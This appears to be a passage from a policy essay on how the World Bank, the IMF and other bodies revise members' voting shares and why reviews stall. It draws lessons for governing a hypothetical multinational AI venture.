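The Bank has held a review every five years since 2010. At a 2015 meeting in Lima, its governors adopted five principles for these reviews, but members disagree about the central one, an "equitable balance of voting power". Under-represented middle-income countries take it to mean that each country's votes should follow its economic weight. Rich countries think developing countries as a group should move toward half the votes, which lets rich countries keep their majority indefinitely.

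Another principle protects the smallest poor members from losing voting power. It covers all low-income countries, and those lower-middle-income countries with less than 0.4% of the shares. Without it, a formula based on GDP and donations would shift voting power from these countries to large economies.

Allotting extra shares to protect countries works badly, though, because they have to pay for the shares and many struggle to. The "basic votes" that every member receives in equal number are free, but the Bank originally set them as a fixed number per member. As it issued more shares, basic votes fell from over 10% of the total to 2.8%, and a reform that began in 2008 raised them only to 5.55%. An AI venture that guaranteed poor members a minimum should therefore set it as a percentage.

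### Seventeen simulations and no change

The 2025 review ended without changing voting power. According to the Development Committee's *Report to Governors at the Spring Meetings on the 2025 Shareholding Review* (2026), 45 countries with 47.5% of the shares held less than the formula would give them, and the other 144 held more. The Bank's board looked at 17 simulations of ways to narrow the gaps. Ten used newly issued shares, six used shares that members might leave unclaimed, and one increased basic votes.

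Issuing new shares requires 75% of the votes, and increasing basic votes requires 85% because it means amending the Bank's charter, the Articles of Agreement. Neither had enough support. The board did agree on measures that did not change countries' votes, such as training for board officials and a slightly larger secondment programme for officials from borrowing countries.

Even the proposal to raise basic votes from 5.55% to 8% of all votes was modest. The combined share of the 25 low-income countries would have risen from about 2% to about 2.3%. The American share would have fallen from about 15.9% to 15.5%, still enough for the United States to block any amendment alone.

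The 2020 review ended the same way. It found 43 countries under-represented, four of them by more than 100%. Board members with over half the votes wanted to close the review without an adjustment, members with just over 20% wanted more work on the options, and members with nearly 30% took no position.

Some opponents argued in 2020 that it was too soon for another change, because countries were still paying for the shares allotted in 2018. Opponents can make that argument at almost every review. The Development Committee's *2025 Shareholding Review* (2025) reported that 13% of the 2018 shares had still not been bought in September 2025, when the next review was well under way.

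### Who can stop a change

The countries that would gain cannot pass a vote on new shares by themselves. If all 45 under-represented countries voted in favour, they would have roughly 47.5% of the votes. To reach the required 75%, they would need another 27.5 points, more than half of what the over-represented countries hold. The United States, Japan and Germany could block the change together, since the voting shares agreed in 2018 give them a total of 26.8%.

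Vestergaard and Wade explain the opposition using policy documents and more than a dozen interviews with Bank staff and current and former board members. They find that the United States objects mainly to giving China more votes. China's shareholding is further below its economic weight than any other country's, so almost any faithful use of the formula would increase its share. Japan, the second-largest shareholder, does not want China to overtake it, and one informant said Japan "would rather sink to the bottom of the sea".

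Britain or France could lose its own board seat if shares changed slightly. The Articles let the five largest shareholders each appoint a board member, while most other countries share one. Britain and France are tied for fifth, and both have kept a seat since 2010 under what began as a temporary measure. If shares followed economic weight, India would move into the top five and Germany would be the only European country left in it. An AI venture could make recalculation easier by not tying privileges to a member's rank.

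Interviewees may describe rival governments' motives less fairly than those of their own governments. But the explanation predicts what happened next. Vestergaard and Wade set out three scenarios for the review in September 2025. In the worst, China received no new shares and basic votes did not increase, and the review ended that way seven months later.

The Articles also give every member a pre-emptive right to buy the same proportion of any new shares the Bank issues as it holds of the old ones. Suppose the four members of the AI venture hold 250 shares each and want to raise the leader's share to 40%. They could issue 250 new shares to the leader alone, which would then hold 500 of 1,250. With pre-emptive rights, however, each of the other three members may claim a quarter of the issue. If all three do, every member buys 62.5 shares and the leader still has 25%.

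A member can therefore refuse to let its share shrink, but only if it can pay for new shares. If the 1,000 old shares were worth 10,000 in total, each slow-growing member would have to pay 625 to keep its quarter. A rich member whose share was due to shrink could afford that much more easily than a poor one. Members can also bargain with this right. In 2018, 92 countries accepted a smaller share, including the United States, which could have insisted on keeping its own.

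The Bank changes shares by issuing new ones, so a large shift also requires a lot of new capital. To raise the leader's share from 25% to 61% this way, the AI venture would have to issue about 90% more shares. If the venture were valued at 10,000, the leader would pay it about 9,000 for the new shares, compared with paying the other members 3,600 for existing ones.

Vestergaard and Wade want to remove the pre-emptive right from the Articles. That may be the hardest reform, because under the Articles an amendment that changes this right needs every member's acceptance.

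### Two delays at the IMF

GDP has only half the weight in the IMF's formula, which members agreed on in 2008. Openness, which has the next largest weight, measures a country's trade and other current payments with other countries. Variability measures how much a country's foreign receipts and capital flows fluctuate, as a sign of how much it might need to borrow. If the leader in the four-member example had 61% of GDP and a quarter of everything else, this formula would give it 42% after compression. The IMF's members would then have to negotiate over whether the leader got any of the increase.

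The IMF's latest quota review, the 16th, ended in December 2023 with a 50% increase in every member's quota and no change in relative shares. Yaregal (2026), in *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota*, puts Ethiopia's quota at 300.7 million SDRs, or about 0.06% of the total. The increase would raise it to 451 million without changing that share. According to the IMF's account of the proposal in Context.ph, many members would also have supported a realignment of shares.

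Even the uniform increase has stalled. It takes effect only after members with 85% of the quotas consent. The IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent Under the 16th GRQ* counts 132 consenting members by late October 2025. But the increase cannot take effect without the United States, which holds more than 15% of the quotas and had not ratified it by April 2026, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *IMFC Chair's summary analysis Spring Meetings 2026* (2026).

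The IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026) moved the deadline by another six months, to 15 November 2026. At its mid-October meeting, the International Monetary and Financial Committee (IMFC), a group of ministers and central bank governors that advises the Fund, was still urging members to complete their domestic approvals.

No member would lose relative share in this increase, so the delay cannot be a fight over ownership. Governments need approval at home, often from a legislature with other priorities, and they face no penalty for being late. The 14th review, agreed in 2010, did move shares toward emerging economies and faced the same obstacle. The IMF's *Status of Consents* describes a series of six-month extensions that began in 2011, and the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2015) proposed another in December 2015, shortly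 before the new quotas took effect.

The second delay concerns relative shares. When the governors approved the 16th review, they asked the IMF's board to develop ways to realign them by June 2025, possibly including a new formula. Ministers repeated that aim in October 2024, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *IMFC Chair's statement analysis Annual Meetings 2024* (2024). Six months later they lowered their aim, asking the board to agree on general principles first, by the spring of 2026, according to the IMFC's *Chair's Statement* (2025). The board missed the June deadline, and the G-24, a group of developing countries, noted the delay that October in *Intergovernmental Group of Twenty-Four on International Monetary Affairs and Development* (2025).

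The board met the new deadline, and its Diriyah Guiding Principles appeared in April 2026. Under these principles, quotas should reflect members' positions in the world economy more closely, protect the poorest members and avoid "excessive change" in any single review (IMF, 2026). The principles contain no percentages or dates. Members disagree about whether the 2008 formula still meets its own standards, but they have agreed to work on a new one.

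The IMF's rules require the 17th review by December 2028. In April the G-24 (2026) called for "timely and meaningful progress" on it. In October, nearly three years after the 16th review, members were still discussing how to begin the 17th. That month China's central bank governor, Pan Gongsheng, asked for agreement on a new formula as soon as possible and a clear timetable, according to TMTPost's *中国人民银行行长潘功胜出席第54届国际货币与金融委员会会议*.

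### What happens if members cannot agree

At the World Bank and the IMF, shares stay the same until a large majority votes to change them, so a member that expects its share to fall only has to withhold its support. At the ECB, recalculated shares take effect without a vote, so a member that wanted to keep its old share would have to persuade the others to change the rule. Shares therefore tend to stay fixed when recalculating them requires the losers' consent, even if the members never intended that.

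The size of the changes alone does not explain the difference. The ECB moved 1.24% of its capital in 2024 without a vote, while the World Bank's 2018 realignment moved about 1.5 percentage points of voting power after three years of intense negotiation. The ECB's changes may be regular partly because the stakes are low, since its shares carry no votes on interest rates, whereas the Bank's carry votes on almost everything. The ECB's rule can also be enforced in the EU's court.

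Intelsat's members recalculated shares every year without the EU's courts, and the strongest member's share fell by more than two thirds. That makes it harder to attribute the ECB's record to European law alone. But the sums at Intelsat, like those at the ECB, were modest.

Requiring a vote on new shares does not always prevent recalculation. UN members vote on each new scale of assessments and still adopt one every three years. No single country can block the vote, and the old scale expires, so the UN needs a new one to bill its members. An AI venture could copy both features, for example by letting its shares lapse after five years and requiring only a simple majority to adopt new ones. This would work only with a cap on votes, because a leading member with more than half the votes could otherwise decide the outcome alone.

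Member countries have sometimes agreed to real changes in their shares. Two reforms at the World Bank raised China's voting power from 2.78% before 2008 to 5.71% after 2018, and developing countries' combined share from 42.6% to 47.4%. The 2018 realignment was part of a package that increased the Bank's capital by more than a fifth and limited every country's loss to 5% of its existing share. Members that wanted a larger bank therefore had a reason to accept slightly smaller shares in it. An AI venture that had to raise money for each new training run would have many more opportunities to make such a bargain.

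Agreement does not guarantee that shares will move. The 2010 reform should have given developing countries 47.19% of the votes, but they had only 46.9% by 2018, largely because some had not taken up their new shares. Often their parliaments had not approved the payment. For a recalculation to take effect automatically, the rule would have to cover payment as well as the calculation. A venture that kept its own share register could record the new holdings itself and, once it was paying dividends, deduct what a member owed from them.

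Who benefits from a stalemate depends on who holds the shares when it begins. At the World Bank, it mostly protects rich countries from larger emerging economies. In the four-member example, it would protect the slow members, because they hold 75% of the votes at founding and could refuse any change that favoured the leader, leaving each member's share at 25%.

With the founding shares in MacAskill's plan, a consent rule would instead protect the American majority. Founders who expect a stalemate might do better to fix the shares openly. They would avoid raising hopes of a change and negotiating every five years. Vestergaard and Wade estimate that the World Bank's talks up to 2010 took hundreds of hours of board members' time and thousands of hours of staff time.

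### What stalled reform has cost

The IMF's delay has a financial cost. Members had meant to replace some of the money the Fund borrows from them with permanent capital. Until the increase takes effect, the Fund has to keep more of its credit lines, and by October 2024 it was arranging loans from individual members in case ratification was late. It can still lend, but it depends more on those willing to lend to it. An AI venture that needed money for a training run could not easily wait three years, particularly if companies outside it were only months behind.

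The claim that stalled reform encouraged rival banks is harder to judge. The New Development Bank, founded by Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, opened in 2015, and the China-led Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank opened in early 2016. The IMF's 2010 quota changes were still unratified for most of that time. Vestergaard and Wade warn that China could put more effort into these rivals if it does not get a larger share of the World Bank.

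The timing fits, but it does not show that more votes would have kept China from founding a bank. China had already gained votes at the World Bank in 2010, and it might have wanted an institution it could lead even if it had gained more. The rival banks have not replaced the World Bank, which Vestergaard and Wade still call the only global development bank, with the New Development Bank as a "very partial exception".

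Both writers also think the gap between promises and results is damaging the Bank's legitimacy. This is plausible but hard to measure, and countries have not left in protest. Votes at the Bank are rare, so the damage would show up mainly in how willing members are to compromise and contribute money.

### The defence of gradual change

The best argument for slow change at the World Bank is that faster change could make it harder for the Bank to raise money. The Bank borrows cheaply because lenders trust it and the countries behind it, and its Lima principles ask all shareholders to protect its top credit rating. One board member from a rich country asked Vestergaard and Wade, "Since when do the customers control a bank?" Rich countries also provide most of the donations to IDA, and might give less if they lost control. An AI venture that raised its capital from members would have fewer lenders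 to reassure, but its suppliers and staff would still want to know who was likely to control it in five years.

Applying a formula abruptly could also harm countries that nobody meant to target. The 144 over-represented members of the World Bank include many small ones, and the formula would take shares from all of them unless the protection for the poorest applied. Smaller steps let members find and correct such effects before much has changed.

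The Development Committee adds that regular small adjustments keep gaps from growing until they are too hard to close. That is a good reason to change shares a little at every review, but it hardly supports two reviews in a row with no change. Small steps can also be slow. If a country held 30% more than the formula gave it, and could lose at most 5% of its share at each review, it would need six reviews, or about 30 years, to come down to its formula share.

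Vestergaard and Wade would limit how far shareholdings can differ from the formula, instead of how much they can change at each adjustment. By 2030, no member's shareholding should differ from the formula by more than 20%. They would also require large shareholders to contribute to IDA, partly to win Washington's support by making China pay more. The proposal would still need American consent, and they think getting it would take a bargain with China that covers much more than the Bank.

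In a fast-moving AI venture, a rule that keeps shares close to members' GDP could conflict with a rule that limits how much shares change at each review. Suppose the four members review their shares every five years. No holding may differ from the GDP key by more than 20%, and no member may lose more than 5% of its share at one review. At the first review, the leader would need at least 30% of the total to satisfy the first rule, but could hold no more than 29% because of the limit on what the other members can lose. Five years later, it would need at least 53% but could hold no more than 32%. The Diriyah principles call for both closer alignment and no excessive change, so founders who copied them would also have to decide which takes priority.
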